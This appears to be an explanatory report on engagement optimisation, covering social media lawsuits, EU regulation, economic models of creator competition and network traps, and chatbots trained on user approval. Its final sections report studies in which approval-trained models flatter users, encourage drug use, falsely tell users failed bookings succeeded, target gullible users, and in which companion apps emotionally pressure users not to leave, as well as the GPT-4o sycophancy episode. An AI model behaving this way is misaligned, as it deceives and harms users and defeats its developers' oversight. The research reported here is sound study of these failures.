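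Another passage, which is harder to defend, describes TikTok's test of a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for an hour. The prompt reduced their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. A project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent", and the company kept the prompt. Staff seem to have accepted that the safeguard barely worked. TikTok replied that the lawsuit quoted outdated documents out of context. Plaintiffs' lawyers do choose the most damaging passages from very large collections, so these documents show what some employees knew or wanted, but not how the companies usually made decisions.

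According to a summary by SCC Online, the judge in New Mexico's case against Meta held that the company knowingly introduced engagement-optimising features that were harmful to adolescents and failed to disclose the risks adequately.

### The American cases

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman identified as K.G.M., who had sued Meta and YouTube for negligence, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Meta had argued that her difficulties came from other parts of her life, including her family. Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it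 to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico Courts, 2026) describes two stages in New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury considered the state's consumer-protection claims in February and March. It found 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, a total of $375 million, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that damages the health, safety or welfare of a community. In August, he ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and to introduce new safeguards for children in the state. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta planned to appeal and that the order set no deadline for the safeguards.

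A separate federal trial began in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting the states' case. It ended eight days later with a settlement. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to change its products for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

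| | New Mexico order | States' settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month, or about 3 hours a day | 2 hours a day unless a parent lifts it |
| Like counts | Hidden from minors by default | Hidden from minors |
| Ranking | No change to the algorithm | Minors can choose a feed without personalisation |
| Endless scrolling and autoplay | No change | Not among the changes the attorney general lists |

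The settlement also requires Meta to block notifications to minors at night and during school hours, and to close the apps to them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent decides otherwise. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

These remedies match the experimental evidence poorly. Both require Meta to hide like counts, which showed no general benefit in Instagram's own trial, but neither restricts autoplay, which affected time spent in a controlled experiment. Biedscheid had legal reasons for not restricting it. KANW (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. He also wrote that endless scrolling and autoplay are common across the industry, so restricting them only at Meta would put the company at an unreasonable competitive disadvantage.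 In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, he left such features to lawmakers and the executive.

Jury selection in a second Los Angeles case began in October. Two teenagers, K.D.B. and S.J., blamed Snapchat's design for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). K.D.B. had also sued Meta, which settled with her on October 30. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2, as CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports. The case ended without a verdict, and the settlements do not establish whether the allegations were true.

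### What a verdict can establish

A civil jury decides whether a claim about particular people is more likely true than not. K.G.M.'s jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her injuries. It did not have to determine how her life would have gone without Instagram, whether the average teenager is worse off, or how much of the harm came from any one feature. Lawyers also chose her case from thousands as an early test, so it can't show how common such injuries are.

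If the verdict survives the appeal, it is some evidence for the weak version of the general claim, that exploitation sometimes happens. Even then, injury is different from exploitation. A product could injure someone who was glad to use it, while another user could regret the hours they spent on it without becoming ill.

The New Mexico ruling covers a whole population, but its standard of causation is lenient. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that Meta was liable because its platforms contributed substantially to the harm, even though the state's youth mental health crisis has many other causes. The ruling also concerns the sexual exploitation of children by adults on the platforms, and much of that evidence has little to do with optimising for engagement. The $375 million penalty punished unfair business practices, so it doesn't measure how much damage the platforms' design did.

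Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's use of digital media, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence will be weaker for each feature tested alone, because the combination matters most. She may well be right, since a notification can start a visit that endless scrolling prolongs. But a court that blames the combination gives designers little guidance about which feature to remove.

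### Whether design can be separated from content

Both March verdicts depended on treating design as separate from what users post, because Section 230 would otherwise have blocked much of the plaintiffs' case. Mike Masnick attacks this distinction in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations if every video showed paint drying, and concludes that the features do nothing without the content. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who considers the distinction "illusory" because arranging other people's posts is what a publisher does. Masnick fears that the same legal theory will be applied to small forums and search engines, which also have to order content.

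The paint example shows that a feature's effect depends on the content, but it doesn't show that the feature has no effect of its own. The Netflix experiment changed autoplay but not the catalogue, and people watched less. Researchers can therefore measure a design's effect for given content, just as they can measure how much more people eat when the same food is served in a larger bowl.

Masnick's argument is stronger against claims about ranking than against claims about autoplay. Autoplay works the same way whatever a video expresses, but a formula that ranks quarrels above holiday photographs selects posts by their content. A law could restrict autoplay without favouring any message, while a rule against showing people what they find hardest to put down would require somebody to judge the posts. Such a rule may also harm useful features. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises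 Meta, told Sataua (2026), in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, that he switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring, and went back.

### The European Commission and TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. These duties apply even if no one has shown that a feature injured a particular person. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

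The Commission first acted against a scheme that explicitly rewarded engagement. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and in August 2024 it made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU. This was an easier case than one against an ordinary feed, because the app rewarded people for engagement whatever they thought of the videos.

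In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that the design of TikTok's main app also broke the law. It named endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender, and said that constantly rewarding users with new content could put them into an "autopilot mode". It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings false and without merit. A preliminary finding lets the company examine the evidence and respond before any final decision.

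The Commission suggested that TikTok disable endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. Biedscheid declined to order changes to most of these features. The Commission has an easier task than an American plaintiff because it has to show only that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk. A final decision against TikTok would therefore not show how many unwanted minutes each feature adds.

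## Competition among creators and between platforms

Most of what fills a feed comes from people outside the company, who adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. If people who film quarrels notice that shouting brings more views, they will film more shouting. A feed can therefore come to exploit a weakness even if the ranking model has learned nothing about it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an adversarial failure, because the creators have their own aims. Some European political parties, for example, told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had pushed them towards more negative posts.

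### Quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between creators. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality to put into it and how many tricks, such as a sensational headline or offensive language. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks. In the simplest version:

engagement = quality + tricks

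user's benefit = α + quality − tricks/t

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here α is the benefit of a post that took no effort, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and γ is the effort that a unit of tricks takes relative to a unit of quality. Because γ is always less than 1, tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. Users refuse any post with a negative benefit. The platform shows each user the most engaging post they would accept, and the creator of that post earns 1.

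Suppose that two creators compete, α and t are both 1, and tricks are free. A post with no quality can carry one unit of tricks before users refuse it, and each extra unit of quality makes room for one more. Both creators use all the room they have, so the one with the higher-quality post wins. No fixed level of quality is stable. If both creators chose 0.5, either could win every time by choosing slightly more. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each picks a level at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A creator who invests 0.7 then wins 70% of the time and just covers the cost, and creators also break even at every other level.

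The table compares this outcome with two alternatives. One ranks posts by quality alone, which is an ideal because platforms usually can't observe quality directly. The other picks at random among the posts users would accept.

| Ranking | Average quality shown | Average tricks shown | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
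| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under engagement-based ranking, creators make good posts but add tricks until the posts are barely worth opening. Users are better off with random selection, even though it gives creators no reason to make any effort. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever α is positive and all users have the same tolerance for tricks. If users' tolerance differs, engagement-based ranking is sometimes better for them.

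Kleinberg's model is a special case of this one, with span as the quality and moreishness as the trick, and its threshold for quitting is also a benefit of zero. The values here match those in the first example of Kleinberg's model, but here the creators use up the user's benefit by competing with one another, and the company only sorts their posts.

In this equilibrium, the posts with the most tricks also have the highest quality, because users put up with extra tricks only if extra quality makes up for them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality never falls as tricks increase if tricks cost creators something and all users are equally tolerant. If tolerance varies, the pattern holds only among posts aimed at the same kind of user, since a creator who targets very tolerant people can use many tricks and offer little quality. A clickbait headline is therefore an unreliable sign of a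 bad article, and a platform that removed every post with one could lose some of its best material.

Making tricks harder to produce can lower the quality of posts. In the example, if a unit of tricks takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, the average quality of the posts shown falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators put into tricks the effort they would have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. But users care about more than quality. In the same example, making tricks harder raises users' benefit slightly, from 0 to 0.08, because creators use fewer of them. Publishing the formulas could therefore raise the quality of posts and still leave users a little worse off.

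When users vary widely in tolerance, each creator aims at one group, and a smaller audience justifies less investment. With two creators, free tricks and N sufficiently distinct groups, the average quality shown under engagement-based ranking can be as low as 1/N, compared with 2/3 under quality-based ranking. With enough groups, engagement-based ranking also produces less engagement than quality-based ranking. An ordinary A/B test would not detect this, because changing the ranking for a few users hardly affects what creators make, and for any fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement.

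*Clickbait vs. Quality* also checks the model against ratings that Milli and colleagues collected from 1,730 Twitter users. It uses the anger that readers saw in a tweet as a measure of the trick and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets got more likes, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Non-political tweets in the chronological feed showed no detectable correlation. Likes are also a poor measure of quality because they are themselves a form of engagement. If people like angry tweets because of the anger, those tweets would get more likes even if they were no better, so this result is weak support for the model.

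The model also assumes that users can judge a post before they open it. Readers often learn that a headline was misleading only after clicking on it, so real users could end up with negative utility.

Experiments with language models show how quickly a supplier can adapt to an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. On a social media task, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. On a sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. Training for approval was enough to produce these increases in deception, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. Simulated audiences may reward different things from real ones, so the percentages don't carry over to actual feeds.

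### Whether competition makes exploitation inevitable

Platforms compete too, and some economists think this makes exploitation unavoidable. In *Phishing for Phools*, the Nobel laureates Akerlof and Shiller argue that sellers will exploit psychological weaknesses as long as there is profit in it. They use "phishing" for any method of getting people to do things that serve the seller's interests but not their own. In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof explained that in a market equilibrium somebody takes up every opportunity for unusual profit, so if a weakness offers one, some business will find it.

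One of their examples is the cinnamon-roll chain Cinnabon. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Phools and Their Money*, they say that if its founders hadn't had the idea, someone else would eventually have had a similar one. On this view, if one company holds back, another will do the exploiting instead. As The New York Review of Books summarises the argument, companies need not be malicious, because those that fail to exploit people lose out to those that do.

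Suppose the teacher spends two hours a day on feeds, split evenly between two apps. If one app adds autoplay and more notifications, it gets 80 minutes and the other gets 40. If both add them, each gets 60 minutes again, but both apps are now worse for the teacher. Neither company can then remove the features alone without losing 20 minutes. The New Mexico judge had a similar worry when he declined to restrict autoplay at Meta alone.

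Ichihashi and Kim (2023), in *Addictive Platforms*, study this kind of rivalry in a fuller model. A platform can make its service more addictive, which reduces the benefit of joining but makes each further minute more attractive. When attention is scarce, adding competitors lowers the quality of the services, because each platform tries to take attention from the others. Limits on use can then make platforms less addictive and leave users better off. The effect of adding competitors is a problem for Cooper and Arnao's view that weak competition is the underlying cause of the harm. More competitors could help if platforms competed by making their services more worth joining, but not if they competed for the time of people who had already joined.

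The market argument is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. It implies that businesses will use profitable weaknesses, but not which weaknesses are profitable. Facebook's extra notifications, for example, turned out to reduce use within about a year. By the same logic, if people would pay for protection from their own lapses, some business should sell it to them. Nor do Akerlof and Shiller think that markets must be left alone. A critical review from the Cato Institute describes their faith in markets as qualified by regulation and by "heroes" who restrain markets. A rule that bound both of the teacher's apps would remove the penalty for acting alone.

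### Subscriptions, reputation and rivals that sell restraint

Subscriptions weaken the incentive to exploit psychological weaknesses, but a subscription service may still treat viewing as a sign that a customer will stay. Netflix, which relied on subscriptions for years, has long used autoplay. Subscription services can also profit from people who forget to cancel.

A company that treats its users badly should suffer a loss of reputation, but Akerlof's account of the 2008 financial crisis shows how competition can weaken this penalty. Credit rating agencies had built up their reputations over almost a century. When the financial industry became more competitive, agencies that gave low ratings lost business, and the agencies began to overrate mortgage securities. Investors kept relying on the ratings until the crash. The agencies were paid by the sellers of the securities, although it was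 the buyers who needed accurate ratings. Feeds funded by advertising have a similar split between those who pay and those who use the service. Users have an advantage over those investors because they notice a lost evening the next morning, though they may blame themselves rather than the app.

Some users want restraint, since most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment would give up money to keep their time limits. But few people use the free limits already on their phones, and a gentler social network would have to attract its users' friends too. It would also start without data. According to *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022), a market with two platforms that learn from their users can settle at any quality between what the best algorithm achieves with one person's data and what it achieves with everyone's. Competition alone therefore doesn't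 guarantee that users get the better service.

The remaining check on platforms is that people can leave. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) describes how this could discipline even a very large platform. If a company loses its users' goodwill, those who care most about quality may leave, which makes the content worse and drives more people away. This check depends on people leaving when a platform no longer benefits them, and many apparently don't.

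### Staying because others stay

Bursztyn and colleagues call a product a trap if people choose to use it but would be better off if nobody did. In 2023 they looked for such traps among American college students, with 371 users of TikTok and 235 users of Instagram in the main samples. They asked each student about three situations, all lasting four weeks:

- The student leaves the app while everyone else at the university stays.
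- The student leaves after the researchers have asked all other participating students to leave too, for payment.
- All participating students leave together, including the student who is answering.

For the first two, the researchers worked out the smallest payment each student would accept. A computer would draw an offer, and a student who would accept less than the offer received the full amount, so students gained nothing by exaggerating. For the third, students could also say they would give up money to make it happen.

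| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average sum students would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users whose choices favoured everyone leaving | 60% | 46% |
| Users who said they would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

The first and third rows differ because leaving alone means missing out. For each person:

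value of using the app = value of the app's existence + cost of being left out

The averages imply that being left out of TikTok would cost a user $79 over four weeks (55 = −24 + 79), and being left out of Instagram would cost $53. Standard estimates of consumer surplus count this cost as a benefit of the app.

The results for Instagram are less clear than the average suggests. The median user needed $10 to accept everyone leaving, so a small majority wanted to keep it. The app with the larger share of unhappy users also depended on the method, since it was TikTok when money was at stake and Instagram when the researchers simply asked. It is safer to say that between a third and three-fifths of these users would prefer the apps gone than to rely on any one of the four percentages.

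The mass deactivation never happened. The researchers had told students that it would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up, but no university reached that level, and they acknowledge that what they told students came close to deception. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of it happening at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were keener for everyone to leave. Only 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Of those, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused, which implies a little under half of the two groups combined. The World Happiness Report (2026) notes that people demand far more to stop using social media than they would pay to use it, so the $55 may overstate what TikTok is worth to them.

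When the researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, students put a large positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, so the students were not just expressing a dislike of technology or misreading the questions. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist, cited by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Entertainment, information and addiction came up less often.

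A student who decides on reflection to stay on Instagram, because she correctly expects her friends to make plans there, is trapped but not exploited. The case is closer to exploitation if her fear of missing out is exaggerated and the company stokes it. We can't tell from the experiment whether such fears are accurate or exaggerated.

Companies have a reason to make being absent from their platforms more unpleasant, since that raises demand just as a better product would. Bursztyn and colleagues cite TikTok, which hides comments from people without an account, and X, which blocks them from seeing full threads. They also suggest that companies may design notifications to highlight the posts people would most regret missing. In *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, Donaldson (2026) reports that research at UNSW Business School similarly concluded that platforms can keep people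 without addicting them if leaving is worse than staying.

### Why quitting corrects less than it seems to

Users tolerate longer sessions before quitting if leaving the platform means being left out. In Kleinberg's first example, the user quit once sessions averaged more than ten items. Suppose staying away now lowers the user's welfare by 4, because friends are still on the app. The user then stays until the benefit of using the app falls below −4, which happens once sessions average more than 14 items. Users with perfect foresight can now end up worse off than if the platform had never existed, which was impossible in the original model.

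The students' answers suggest how large this margin could be. A TikTok user with the average values is $24 worse off over four weeks because the app exists, yet TikTok could become another $55 worse for them before they would quit while others stayed. A steady number of users is therefore poor evidence that a platform benefits them.

This also affects how to read the experiments that paid people to deactivate their accounts. Felton (2026) points out that such trials usually measure what happens when one person quits while their friends stay. Critics of social media mostly worry about what happens when a whole generation joins. Someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay may sleep better but miss invitations, and the small average gains in mood combine the two effects. Those averages could understate the benefit of everyone leaving, though the trials can't show by how much.

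Leaving together is hard to organise and may not last. The average TikTok user wanted $39 to stay away even after the researchers had asked everyone else to leave. So if a whole campus agreed to quit, each student would be tempted to go back, and the agreement could collapse. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that giving people a way to coordinate may not be enough to free them from the trap.

People who leave a platform together may move to another feed. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 young TikTok users in January 2025, when the United States was about to ban the app. They asked how much each person would need to be paid to give up another app, either if the ban removed everyone from TikTok or if only that person left. For Instagram, the share who wanted more under the ban exceeded the share who wanted less by 25 percentage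 points. For YouTube and Snapchat, the gap was about 16 points. Rival platforms therefore become more attractive when everyone leaves TikTok than when one person does.

The same paper describes a challenge in which more than 800 students at the University of Chicago limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut from those two apps, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier studies, people who left apps on their own spent between 9% and 41% of the time they freed up on other social apps. The challenge had no control group, so something else may explain part of the increase. The data came from Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Leonardo Bursztyn founded Nomo and owns shares in it, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that people want to leave together, although this result does little to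 promote the product.

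## Chatbots trained on user approval and continued use

A chatbot writes its own replies, so unlike a feed, it doesn't need creators to supply whatever its training rewards. It can also fit each reply to one person, because users describe their problems in their own words and some chatbots can draw on earlier conversations. A chatbot trained to win approval may therefore learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

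### How approval becomes a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that can already predict text, trains it on examples of ideal answers, then tunes it by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules, and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights shape the chatbot's behaviour, much as the weights in a feed's formula shape what the feed shows.

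Users can supply such a signal by choosing between two replies or by giving a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer can also reward continued use, for example by training a second model to predict whether a reply will lead the user to write again and rewarding the chatbot for replies that score well. Even a company that never trains on usage can select for it by releasing the version that people use most in an A/B test. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in its tests before a release.

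Developers have usually relied on paid raters for this feedback. Users' ratings are free and come from the people the product is for. But a user's messages contain clues about the person who will rate the answer, so training on users' ratings can reward a chatbot for treating a gullible person differently from a sceptical one. With paid raters, the chatbot normally has no information about who will score its answer, so training can only reinforce tricks that work on raters in general.

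Chatbots also have an advantage over feeds because people usually open a chatbot for a purpose and choose the topic themselves, and they can often check whether the answer worked.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards approval and nothing else. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and placed it in four kinds of conversation:

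- In therapy conversations, the user feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and approves of replies that support the temptation.
- In booking conversations, the user asks for a flight or something similar, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and dislikes hearing about it.
- In advice conversations, the user is undecided about a harmful act, such as trying smoking. A user who goes ahead has a good experience and rates the chatbot well.
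- In political conversations, the user asks a loaded question and approves of agreement.

Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle. Nobody showed the chatbot how to manipulate anyone, but its replies varied at random, and training made the ones that scored well more likely.

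Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme. The chatbot encouraged drug use and agreed with any political view, however extreme. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded, questioned whether they should travel at all, or ignored the failure. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Each training conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so the harm didn't depend on the kind of long-term planning a recommender would need to tamper with its users.

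In these first tests, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, giving them background details that suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also did this when the details didn't mention gullibility.

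A hypothetical example shows why training would produce this policy. Suppose that 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 20% of the time, while the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice gets approval in 78.8% of conversations, and giving everyone encouragement gets it in 21.2%. Giving each group the response it prefers gets approval in 80%. A developer who looks only at the average would see a gain of 1.2 percentage points over honest advice for everyone, but not that the 2% now get encouragement instead.

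Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in standard safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training examples. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced harmful replies in the therapy conversations. Second, they had another language model remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, although training on the borderline conversations that remained could still produce harmful behaviour. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting.

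Experiments with simulated users can't establish how many real people would reward harmful replies, or how consistently. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, but argue that the result matters if a small minority of real users behave this way. Real ratings may be too sparse and noisy for training to identify such a minority, and commercial developers combine approval with other signals that might limit the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite evidence from real people. In concurrent work by Wen and co-authors, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions.

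### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally ran a similar experiment on its users when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

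Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' impressions, and it released the update.

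The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this looks mainly like a failure to account for an additional cause of approval. People press thumbs-up because a reply helped them, but also because it agreed with them, and training can raise approval by increasing either helpfulness or agreement. Regressional failure can't explain it, because random errors in the ratings would not push the model towards flattery in particular. An extremal failure may also have occurred, since changes that looked harmless individually caused problems together. The adversarial type fits poorly, because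 no outside party was gaming the ratings.

The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they used the same kind of evidence as the new training signal. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. In the experiments on reward-model over-optimisation, researchers could see the true score fall because they measured it separately. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a separate measure was the judgement of its expert testers, which it overruled.

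The case is good evidence that optimising for approval can defeat a developer's goal in a real product. It is weaker evidence about how much users were exploited, since OpenAI didn't report how many people acted on bad advice or later regretted it. It also shows that a company can notice and reverse such a failure within days, at least when the change is sudden and easy to see. A model that became slightly more flattering with every update might not provoke the same reaction.

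OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account added that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. That August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also introduced break reminders for long sessions.

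In the same statement, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. Return visits are a better sign of usefulness than time spent, since a good answer can end a session early. But people may also come back because the chatbot tells them they are right.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people prefer such a chatbot and how it affects their judgement. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts whose writers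 the community had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure for those posts is zero because of how the researchers chose them. Any independent adviser would sometimes disagree with the community, but one that sides with the user in half of these cases provides little independent check on the user's view.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the crowd had blamed in a conflict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares the average ratings of people who got approving replies with those of people who got disapproving ones.

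| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Tone made no detectable difference to these effects. People trusted advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the advice influenced them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

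Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained on ratings would therefore reward sycophancy, and one that trained on return visits instead might do the same. People often described the approving chatbot as fair or objective, so many of them apparently didn't realise they were getting agreement instead of an assessment. On Bernheim and Rangel's terms, that misunderstanding would be a reason to set aside people's preference for the approving chatbot.

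The experiments have no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Without one, the differences could come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who refused to apologise may have been right. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and an intention to return after a single conversation. Cheng and colleagues didn't track whether people came back or later regretted the advice.

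### Companions that resist goodbyes

The product of a companion app is conversation with a character that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In 1,200 conversations with six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user and said after four exchanges that it was leaving.

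The researchers classed 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as emotionally manipulative. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none. The most common type of manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say the same, so the total includes mild remarks as well as threatening ones.

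In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Each received one of six replies at random and could leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Likelihood of quitting the app |
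|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that the character has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Character grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claim that the character needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained neither effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many answered politely, as if it would be rude to walk out on the character.

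This resembles moreishness in Kleinberg's model, because the reply extends a session after the user has decided to stop. The evidence is imperfect because the experimenters told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. Even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half to the session, although an app could use it every night.

The threat of losing customers would deter only some of these tactics. Having the character grab the user or claim to need them made people much more likely to say they would quit. The hint kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit. A company that tested all five tactics and tracked session length and departures would probably drop the crude ones and keep the hint.

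### Designed retention and learned behaviour

A chatbot that begs a user to stay may do so because somebody instructed it to, because training rewarded long conversations, or because it is imitating how people talk in novels and messages. De Freitas and colleagues take the absence of such pleas in Flourish as a sign that a company's intentions matter. That is plausible, but the reply looks the same in each case, so an outside audit can't tell which cause produced the pleas in the other apps.

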